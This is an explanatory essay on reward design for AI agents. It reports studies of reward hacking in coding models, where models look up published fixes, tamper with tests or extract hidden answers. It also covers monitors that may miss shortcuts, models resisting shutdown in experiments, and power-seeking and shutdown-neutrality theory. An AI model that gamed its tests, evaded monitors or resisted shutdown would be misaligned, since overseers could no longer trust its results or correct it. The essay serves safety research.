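The agent's loss from pursuing the test instead of the event has a similar bound. For attainment, the loss is at most the false positive rate under the policy the agent learns plus the false negative rate under the best policy. In the docking example, the bound is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the actual loss is 0.8. For avoidance, the loss is at most the false negative rate under the learned policy plus the false positive rate under the best policy.

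False negatives are usually harder for a designer to find than false positives. An attainment agent's false positives are all among the runs where the indicator recorded the event, so the designer can inspect a sample of those. An avoidance agent's false negatives are among the runs where the indicator recorded nothing, which are nearly all of the runs if the agent is doing well.

### Language models trained on pass/fail tests

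Companies that train language models to write software often use a proxy indicator as the reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes a system in which each task comes from a real repair to a public software project. The model starts with the code as it was before the repair and earns the reward if its version passes the project's tests. The team keeps a set of tests only if the old code fails it and the human repair passes it. This check covers only two versions of the program, so the tests may still misjudge the many others a model could write. Some tests produce false negatives, rejecting correct code because, for example, they require a spelling mistake from the original repair.

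The Qwen team treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives, in which an agent passes the tests by exploiting a flaw instead of solving the task, for example by looking up the published repair or editing the tests. The team had deleted each project's later history and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it, but the model still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of its runs. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Runs in which the model tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41% of the time, but this may be because the model tampered mostly on tasks it couldn't solve.

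The team then compared training on the tests alone with training that also penalised shortcuts that a monitor detected. These are the averages over three benchmarks.

| Result | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor looks almost eight percentage points better when judged only by the tests. Its pass rate could rise during training even while a growing share of its successes came from shortcuts.

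But the monitor is also a proxy indicator, this time for behaviour the model should avoid. Penalising the shortcuts it detects can push the model towards ones it misses. The team used the monitor both to train the model and to measure the result, so any run with an undetected shortcut is counted as honest in the 60.5% figure.

Reward hacking also distorts evaluations. In a June post, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, described trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

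| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

The same evaluation gives estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR treats the false positives. METR considers none of them robust. Even the lowest figure assumes that METR detected all the cheating.

METR was nevertheless reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. It credits this visibility partly to OpenAI not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they may have learned to evade detection. An avoidance agent that exploits false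 negatives would look the same from outside as one that behaves well.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate of exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. However, models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses reward hacking only when they can solve the task honestly. In 72% of the episodes with reward hacking, the model's chain of thought included an explicit justification for the exploit.

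Researchers can measure false positives more reliably if they create the loophole themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants one in each of 89 coding environments, so software can automatically detect when an agent uses it. The method can't measure how often agents find loopholes that nobody planted.

### Why lists of things to avoid are incomplete

The Qwen team's monitor relies on a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original repair or searching for its identifying code. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer checks a sample of runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list. The list has to keep growing because the model can discover shortcuts that did not appear in earlier runs.

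Leaving an item off a list produces a false negative, which an avoidance agent exploits but an attainment agent does not. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 routes, 60 of which are harmful. If the designer forbids 59 of them, the robot will take the remaining harmful route whenever that route earns slightly more than the safe ones. If the designer instead rewards only ten approved routes, the robot may miss a faster safe route, but it has no reason to take a harmful one. This is a good argument for specifying what the agent should do rather than what it should avoid.

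The argument works only if the positive instruction is narrow. "Make the tests pass" is a positive instruction, but it also rewards cheating. A narrow instruction, though, rules out solutions the designer hasn't thought of. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A designer who rewarded only a list of approved steps would lose this advantage.

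Marklund and colleagues also describe an agent that exploits both false negatives and false positives. The agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds so that dangerous conditions no longer trigger shutdowns that would count as outages, which creates false negatives for something the designer wanted to avoid. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing, which creates false positives for something the designer wanted to achieve. Together, these changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually fix a particular failure after finding it, but they argue that there are too many possible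 failures to list in advance.

An agent can satisfy more items on a list of desirable features without doing better work. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, grades medical answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore reports scores adjusted for length. Of the eight models it compares, GPT-5.1 gives the longest answers and ranks first before the adjustment, with 64.2 points, but last after it, with 50.9. The scores don't show whether training on such criteria caused the long answers. But when the Qwen team trained models to build web pages, with rewards from a judge that saw only the code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the finished page in a browser avoided the problem.

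Combining a positive goal with a prohibition can also prevent a misleading score. OpenAI tests whether its models overwrite a user's changes while working on a task. A model that did nothing would pass this test, so OpenAI also reports how often the model completes the task without overwriting the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on avoiding overwrites, but the same on the combined measure.

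### A small reward for a useful step

A designer may reward the agent for being in an intermediate state as well as for reaching the goal, perhaps because rewarding only the goal gives too sparse a signal. If the agent earns this reward at every time step it spends in the intermediate state, it may stay there forever. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with three states. We can picture them as a robot waiting for a parcel, holding one and having just delivered one.

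While the robot waits, a parcel arrives with probability 0.01 per step, so the average wait is 100 steps. The reward is −1 for each step the robot holds a parcel and 100 for each delivery. The robot can deliver a parcel one step after receiving it, and then has to wait for the next. An average cycle takes 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.97 per step. Holding a parcel forever gives an average reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

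Suppose the designer replaces the penalty for holding a parcel with a reward of 5, only a twentieth of the reward for delivery.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver each parcel | 105/102 = 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Hold the first parcel forever | 5 | −1 |

The robot never delivers anything. Any reward above about 0.99 for holding a parcel has the same effect, even though a delivery is worth 100.

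The trap depends on the long wait for a parcel. If a parcel arrived every 15 steps on average, a cycle would take 17 steps and earn an average proxy reward of 105/17, or about 6.2, per step, so the robot would deliver. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often visit high-reward states and can stay in, or keep returning to, a state that is useful but has low true reward.

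The designer could give the reward of 5 only when the robot picks up a parcel, so that holding it for longer would earn nothing extra. But if the robot could put the parcel down, it could collect the reward again by picking it back up. In a boat-racing game that Marklund and colleagues cite, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the robot would lose the 5 whenever it let go of the parcel.

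A learned reward can have the same fault without anyone deciding to reward the useful step. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps and prefer the one that leads to a better future. A standard algorithm assumes they are judging only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this algorithm learns each state's value, up to a constant, instead of its reward. In the parcel example, the learned rewards are 0 for waiting, 97.1 for holding and 99.0 for delivery. Holding the parcel now earns almost as much reward as delivering it, and the robot can hold it at every step.

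In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. In one experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, possibly because it could keep collecting reward. The same could happen with an agent that is meant to shut itself down. If it earns a reward for each step towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting the reward.

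The theorem covers only the three-state example, and a designer who watched the robot would soon notice the problem and fix it. Marklund and colleagues note that the agent might then get stuck on another useful step. They also mention a learned reward that doesn't create the trap because it penalizes each action by how far it falls short of the best one. Staying put with a parcel would have a negative reward, and delivering it a reward of 0. But in earlier experiments, agents did badly when the learned reward only approximated this quantity.

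### How much information does a safe objective need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make an outcome-based objective safe. A consequentialist objective, in the paper's terms, judges only the outcome and not the actions that led to it. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is safe if this policy's expected true reward is at least some threshold V. The threshold can't be higher than the best expected reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The paper proves that a safe objective satisfies

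information ≥ (1/a) × D

Here "information" is the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. To calculate a, take the highest probability with which any policy can produce a given outcome, and average it over the possible environments. The largest such average, over all outcomes, is a. The other factor is

D = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

where ε is the average true reward from perfectly optimising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is large when an unrelated objective leads to almost no true reward.

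The paper first proves a simple case. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, and the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time.

1. Give each outcome one of a million labels at random. The environment makes one label's outcomes attainable and rules out all the others.
2. The agent produces the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. Each label has its own highest-ranked outcome, so there are a million of these.
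3. The designer fixes the proxy before knowing which label is attainable. About half of the million top outcomes must therefore be safe.
4. Without any information about the true reward, a top outcome would be safe with probability 0.001. Raising this to 0.5 takes about 4 bits per label, which makes 4 million bits in total.

The proxy has to contain a contingency plan, because the designer doesn't know which good outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

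Four million bits is only half a megabyte, and Marklund and colleagues argue that real tasks need far more. For a coding agent, an outcome is the record of everything it will observe, which might take terabytes to describe. The plan might have to list millions or billions of these outcomes.

The formula doesn't readily support such large numbers. For D to reach a terabyte with V = 0.5, ε would have to be less than 1 divided by 2 to the power of ten trillion. But ε includes half the standard deviation of the true reward, so a standard deviation of just 0.002 limits D to about 4 bits. A plan for a billion outcomes would then need at least half a gigabyte. Companies already train models on much more data than that, although not all of it carries information about what people want. The true requirement may exceed the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

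The theorem's assumptions matter even more. It treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into groups with the same reward. The bound then depends on how often the agent can reach some member of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes may tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But some broad groups, such as all the outcomes in which the agent has done nothing, are attainable in almost every environment. If a is 1, the bound in the example falls to 4 bits. An instruction to do nothing is useless, but it is short and should be safe.

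The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. People have long worked to make the things they want easier to get, so good outcomes are probably easier to attain than this assumption implies.

Some objectives are easy to state completely. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for any other position. A player cares about the queen only as a means of winning, so the reward doesn't need to include it. For harder cases, Van Roy suggests the agent should keep learning what people want while it acts. For example, when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether he meant his food too. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent because it assumes the designer fixes the objective in advance.

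Limiting how hard the agent optimises can also help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on an uninformed policy if a penalty keeps the agent close to that policy. This fits the earlier result that disagreement can't rise far when no trajectory becomes much more likely. They prove only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, so the designer still has to find them. They also note that many current systems stop learning before deployment and then don't explicitly optimise any objective. It is an open question whether these systems behave as if they did.

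### What counts as a catastrophe?

The benchmark for catastrophe in the information argument was what an agent would achieve by perfectly optimising an unrelated objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) had worked with such a definition, but in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* they call it problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They replace it with two other reference values.

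- The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent.
- The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a trajectory that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the trajectory is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

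performance ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

At η = 0, this includes anything no better than having no agent. At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits of the current state and of what people would have done next.

The paper calculates the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48 by 48 grid. The reward is close to 1 near a good cell and close to −1 near a bad one. Past human activity has brought the state near the good cell, and further activity tends to move it closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, because a trajectory chosen without regard to the two cells is equally likely to pass near either. An agent that reduces the value to 3.9 is therefore 0.5-catastrophic, while one that reduces it to 7.7 does harm but is only about 0.013-catastrophic.

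The reference point for a total catastrophe is higher than the lowest possible value, because a misaligned agent causes harm as a by-product of pursuing something else, rather than by trying to minimise the true reward. Minimising the true reward would require knowing what people want as precisely as a perfectly helpful agent does, since reversing a ranking preserves all its information. Marklund and colleagues compare a misaligned agent to people who cut down a rainforest. The result is catastrophic for the animals, but people who wanted the animals to suffer could do much worse.

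The building game Minecraft illustrates the point. Suppose a designer wants a particular city and has a phobia of spiders, so the worst possible result is a city of giant spiders. A random arrangement of blocks would destroy everything the player had built, but it would almost certainly contain neither the desired city nor the city of spiders. An agent would have to aim for the spiders to produce them.

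This difference can disappear in small problems. The faulty fall detector made a fall certain, and the parcel robot earned the lowest possible average, although neither agent was optimizing for harm. When there are only a few possible outcomes, an agent can easily reach the worst one by accident. In a large environment, the worst outcomes may be as rare and specific as the best.

The definition relies on the simplest distribution, which depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect all common languages to agree, but their argument is informal. The scale fails if human activity makes things worse, because the baseline can then be lower than the orthogonal value.

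The definition also uses averages, which can hide a small chance of disaster. In the grid example, an agent with a 99% chance of raising the value to 8 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0 has an expected value of 7.92. This is above the baseline, so the agent's performance doesn't count as catastrophic to any degree.

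## What else will an agent do to secure or prevent an event?

Even when an indicator is always right, the reward depends only on the event. The agent is therefore indifferent between two policies that give the event the same probability, even if one of them floods the building. If flooding the building raises the probability of docking from 0.99 to 0.990001, an attainment agent floods it. An avoidance agent would do the same to lower the probability of a fall by 0.000001.

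In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) recalls a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing hardware. The machine may well predict that people would object, but it leaves them no resources because leaving any would lower its chance of finding the proof.

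Turner proposes attainable utility preservation, a method for penalising side effects. It rewards the agent for its task and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Breaking a machine, for example, puts many other goals out of reach. In small grid environments, the method made agents cautious even when Turner generated the other goals at random. As with any penalty, the designer still has to find the right size for it.

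### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Suppose an agent chooses once among k + 1 permanent states, one of which is shutdown. The designer picks one of these states at random to be the event. An attainment agent must choose that state, while an avoidance agent can choose any other. Shutdown is therefore optimal for an attainment agent with probability 1/(k + 1) and for an avoidance agent with probability k/(k + 1).

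| With k = 99 | Attainment | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Goals for which shutdown is optimal | 1 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
| Goals for which nothing else is optimal | 1 in 100 | None |
| Average loss if someone forces the agent to shut down | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The avoidance agent is merely indifferent to shutdown, though it looks far more willing to shut down than the attainment agent. If it picks at random among its best states, it shuts down one time in 100 on average, as often as the attainment agent. A tiny extra reward is then enough to determine its choice. If every state except shutdown offers 0.001 for some small job, all 100 avoiders stay on. If staying on reduces the reward by 0.001 instead, 99 of them shut down. The attainers would need an incentive of nearly 1 to choose differently.

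The count also depends on the event covering only a small share of the states. If the event covers m randomly chosen states, shutdown is optimal for attainment with probability m/(k + 1) and for avoidance with probability 1 − m/(k + 1). An agent that must avoid 99 of the 100 states has the same task as one that must reach the remaining state.

### An avoidance agent on guard

In the toy count, an agent that shuts down avoids every event except shutdown itself, but some events can happen without the agent. Suppose a robot watches a warehouse for fires. The probability of a serious fire is 0.05 if the robot shuts down and 0.01 if it stays on guard. With a penalty of 1 for a fire, the expected reward is −0.05 for shutdown and −0.01 for guarding, so the robot resists shutdown. It would give up any amount of other reward below 0.04 to stay on, or any amount below 4 if the penalty were 100.

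An arsonist's robot that gets a reward of 1 for the same fire would prefer to shut down. Whether an agent resists shutdown depends both on whether the designer chose attainment or avoidance and on how shutdown changes the probability of the event. If only the agent can cause the event, such as its own fall down the stairs, shutdown usually reduces the probability to 0, so an avoidance agent has no reason to resist.

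### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner's theorems extend the count to many more environments and reward functions, and Turner concludes that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates the 2021 version by Turner and colleagues, which assumes a finite Markov decision process, rewards attached to states and an agent that acts optimally.

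In the theorems, a state's power is the average, over possible reward functions, of the best value the agent can achieve from there. This value excludes the reward for the current state and is multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ, which keeps it finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In the toy world, with a reward of 1 per step in a randomly drawn state, the start has power 1, because the agent can still reach every target, and shutdown has power 1/(k + 1). With a penalty of 1 per step instead, the start has power 0 and shutdown has power −1/(k + 1). The agent loses power by shutting down in both cases, but with k = 99 the attainer loses 99 times as much.

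The theorems define what "most" reward functions favour by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose the agent can enter one region only through action A and another only through action B, and the first region contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do after B. Then A, the action with more options, is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as B. Shutdown usually leaves the fewest options, because the agent can only stay shut down.

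The result holds for the avoidance agent even though that agent has little reason to prefer staying on. With a penalty in one of the 100 states, staying on is optimal in all 100 shuffled versions and shutdown is optimal in 99, so "at least as many" holds by a single version.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the reward functions that make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, because a trained agent's goal is not a random draw from all reward functions. Several reward functions can fit the same training behaviour. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

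Krakovna and Kramar put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and cannot reach any state it saw in training. They then argue by swapping rewards.

1. Suppose shutdown is optimal under some reward function that fits the training data.
2. The agent visits the shutdown state once, but it can return again and again to certain other states, called recurrent states.
3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state. The agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
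4. The swap changes only states the agent has never seen, so the new reward function fits the training data as well as the old one.

With n such recurrent states, each reward function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. If all the reward functions are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1). The discount factor must be high enough that the expected discounted number of visits to each recurrent state exceeds 1. For a state that the agent first reaches after 10 steps and can revisit every 10 steps, γ must be above about 0.93.

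Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which excludes the usual avoidance reward of −1 in the event state and 0 elsewhere. A designer could meet this assumption by adding 1 to every reward, but that can change which choice is optimal. Suppose a run in the toy world ends after one visit to shutdown. With the usual reward, shutdown is optimal for k of the k + 1 avoiders. With 0 in the event state and 1 elsewhere, shutdown gives a reward of 1 once, while another safe state gives 1 at every step, so shutdown is optimal for none of them (if k is at least 2). The theorem therefore covers an avoidance agent that is rewarded for each step without the event, but not one that is only penalized when the event happens.

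### Do these counts predict what an agent will do?

Thorstad objects that designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling. A count over all reward functions shows that a designer has to use some judgement, not that the designer will fail. The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. In the toy world, replacing the one shutdown state with 99 sheep-counting states would raise the share of attainers that go there from 1 in 100 to half.

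Defenders of the theorems could reply that a sophisticated agent would see no real difference between counting one sheep and counting another. But they would then be relying on what the agent values instead of the number of states. If they instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) challenges Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all reward functions compatible with training are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new situations, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour unfamiliar ones. This is a strong objection to the figure n/(n + 1). CoinRun shows that agents can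 also carry the wrong lesson into new situations, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Thorstad also points out that agents may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that wanting to avoid shutdown is far from disempowering humanity. These points matter for real systems, but they don't help with an agent whose only objective is an indicator, because it has no other goal to limit what it does. The guard's resistance follows from comparing 0.05 with 0.01 and doesn't depend on any count of reward functions.

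Some evidence comes from language models with a task to finish. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared.

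*ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents. Some agents that didn't comply said they were giving priority to the task, as an attainment agent would if shutdown stopped it from finishing. But the effect of clearer instructions suggests that some models were unsure which instruction took priority, rather than determined to finish.

### When shutdown is the event

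A designer can also make shutdown the event. With a reward of 1 for shutting down, an agent that controls its own off switch turns itself off at once and does no work. The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson suggest making the agent do useful work to get shut down.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) see two dangers in rewarding an agent for being shut down. The agent might misbehave on purpose so that people turn it off, and it might do serious harm to make sure that nobody can turn it on again. The second danger depends on the form of the reward, because a restart reduces the agent's total reward if it is rewarded for every step it is off, but not if it gets a single reward for the first shutdown. The first danger remains under both forms. For example, if people turn a robot off with probability 0.3 when it works well and 0.9 when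 it breaks things, the robot will break things to get turned off.

With a penalty of 1 for shutdown, the agent resists everyone who might turn it off, including people with good reasons.

Most agents have some other objective, and shutdown affects how well they achieve it. Let U be the value of carrying on, D the value of shutting down, and p the probability that someone presses the off button. The expected return is

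pD + (1 − p)U = U − p(U − D)

If U is larger than D, the agent gains from any reduction in p, and if D is larger, it gains from any increase. It therefore has an incentive to tamper with the button unless U and D are exactly equal. In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a more general version, set out in Thorstad (2026), that doesn't assume the agent maximises an expected reward. It assumes instead that the agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, that it plans by working backwards, and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

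Thorstad replies that the model leaves out the request. A person who asks an agent to shut down gives it evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that one guard robot in 100 is faulty, and that a faulty robot on guard has a 0.5 chance of causing a fire. Staff request shutdown for 90% of faulty robots and 1% of sound ones. After a request, the probability that the robot is faulty is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099) = 0.48

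The risk of fire is now at least 0.24 if the robot stays on guard and 0.05 if it shuts down, so an avoidance agent shuts down. The request has this effect because the staff want to prevent the same event that the robot is meant to avoid. If they wanted to stop the robot because it was about to run someone over, their request would not change its estimate of the fire risk. Thorstad's other reply is that an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had tampered with the button after a request. An agent with only an indicator objective lacks this concern.

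### Events the agent cannot influence

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event unriggable if, after every history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Any other event is riggable. The event in the running example is riggable, because the agent chooses whether its probability is 0.2 or 1. Someone else's coin landing heads is unriggable, because the agent can't affect its probability, even though that probability changes from 0.5 to 0 or 1 when the coin lands.

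An unriggable event has a probability gap of zero at the start. Conversely, if the gap is zero at the start, it is zero after every history that can occur. Suppose that after some such history the agent could choose between two ways of continuing that give the event different probabilities. Then two policies that can reach that history, and differ only in what they do after it, would give the event different probabilities from the start, so the starting gap would not be zero.

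An indicator reward for an unriggable event gives the agent nothing to do. The indicator can still be useful as a switch between two other rewards. If I is the indicator, the agent receives

I × R₁ + (1 − I) × R₀

and pursues R₁ or R₀ depending on how likely it thinks the event is. If the event is riggable, the agent may manipulate it to get the easier of the two rewards.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink and later serves drinks. Half the visitors are old enough, and judging by a visitor's looks gives the right answer two times in three. The robot loses 1 for asking for identification. A human checks 1% of the remaining visitors and corrects any mistake, and the robot also loses 1 for each correction. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

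| Wristband policy | Expected penalty | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who look old enough | 1/300 | 1/2 | 0.497 |
| Everyone | 1/200 | 199/200 | 0.99 |

The robot gives everyone a wristband. One remedy is to replace the event "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification". Whether the new event holds depends only on the visitor's age, which the robot can't change, so the event is unriggable. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

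For shutdown, a designer could similarly use "the operator would have pressed the button if the robot had stood still". But the robot would then respond to what the operator would have done rather than to what the operator does. Armstrong and O'Rourke have another method that uses real decisions. In the concert example, drinks affect the reward only for visitors whom a human has checked. The robot can influence neither a visitor's age nor who gets checked. It also never knows that a visitor's drinks will not affect the reward, so it treats every visitor as though their drinks might.

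### Paying the agent for what it loses

If an agent resists shutdown because U is larger than D, a designer can add the difference to its reward for shutting down. Thornley and colleagues describe this approach, utility indifference, as a correction that always makes shutdown worth as much as carrying on. The guard robot would receive 0.04 on shutting down, which raises the value of shutdown from −0.05 to −0.01. It would then accept shutdown if resisting reduced its reward by any amount.

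The compensating reward has to be exact. With 0.039, the robot still gains by resisting shutdown, and with 0.041 it gains by getting itself turned off. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the reward must be calculated from the agent's own estimates, even if they are wrong, because the agent acts on them. The reward stops the robot from resisting but doesn't replace its work, so the warehouse is still five times as likely to burn after shutdown.

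Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar payment to move an agent from one reward function to another. The agent receives what it could have earned under the old function, minus what it expects to earn under the new one. Until the change, it acts as if the old function would last forever, and afterwards it pursues the new one. They warn that the payment is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. Subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new function gives the agent a small reason to keep the payment.

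Indifference can also make an agent careless. Suppose an agent receives a constant c if an unriggable event Z happens and its ordinary reward otherwise. Its expected return is

c × P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected reward if Z does not happen)

The agent can't change P(Z), so it chooses whatever is best if Z does not happen. If Z is a shutdown that the robot can neither cause nor prevent, the robot won't spend effort arranging a replacement guard beforehand. Thornley and colleagues raise a related problem with utility indifference, which gives an agent no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

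### Training an agent to be neutral about how long it runs

Thornley and colleagues try to remove the agent's preference for a longer run instead of compensating it for a shorter one. They train the agent to prefer some trajectories over others of the same length, but to choose at random between trajectories of different lengths, which is what they mean by having no preference.

The agent plays many short runs in the same environment. In run i, the usual reward is multiplied by

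λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose that λ is 0.9 and that, after ten runs with two possible lengths, the agent has chosen the long one eight times. The multiplier is now 0.73 for a long run and 1.37 for a short one. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and do as well as it can within that length.

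In the main test, the agent collected coins on a grid. A run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with each reward for 131,072 runs. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if it always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value it collects, given the length it chose.

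| Measure | Ordinary reward | Reward for neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Usefulness | 0.936 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 means the agent chooses one length about 97% of the time. The new reward therefore almost removed the preference for long runs, with little loss of usefulness.

Thorstad (2026) argues that this measure of usefulness hides the main drawback of neutrality. An agent that always presses the button can collect 3 per run, while a neutral one averages 2.5. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thornley and colleagues deliberately left this loss out of their measure because they think an agent that reliably chooses the more profitable length is too risky.

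A neutral agent would not necessarily choose at random whether to resist shutdown in the real world, where its actions only shift the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between lengths would not give anything up to shift these probabilities, just as someone happy to decide by a coin toss would not pay to bias the coin. If resisting shutdown always means giving something up, the agent doesn't resist. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves a version of this conclusion under further conditions. Whether trained agents meet those conditions is an open question, and Thornley and colleagues call their own argument somewhat speculative.

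*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) repeated the training with neural networks and tested the agents on grids they had not seen. Agents trained with PPO and A2C, two standard learning algorithms, both scored 0.74 for usefulness, and scored 0.75 and 0.77 respectively for neutrality. With two possible lengths, a neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, so neutrality only partly carried over to the new grids. The PPO and A2C agents were still 11% and 17% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

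Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models. In an update of 7 October 2026, they said the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results. They reran the experiments with larger models and the options in random order, and report that the models are still neutral and useful in new contexts.

Neutrality addresses only one side effect. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent can still prefer the one that floods the building.

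### Asking for enough instead of the most

A designer can also ask an agent for a stated probability of success rather than the highest possible one. Such an agent is called aspiration-based. Suppose a robot docks with probability 0.93 if it leaves its off switch alone and 0.99 if it disables the switch. An attainment agent disables it. An agent that needs a probability of at least 0.9 has no reason to disable the switch, but one that needs at least 0.95 does.

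For avoidance, the designer states a highest acceptable risk. If the guard robot has to keep the risk of fire at or below 0.05, it can accept shutdown. If the limit is 0.04, it can accept shutdown with probability q as long as

0.01 + 0.04q ≤ 0.04

so q can be at most 0.75. The designer therefore has to know roughly what the agent can achieve without doing harm. If the level is too demanding, the agent resists shutdown, and if it is too lenient, the agent may do its job badly.

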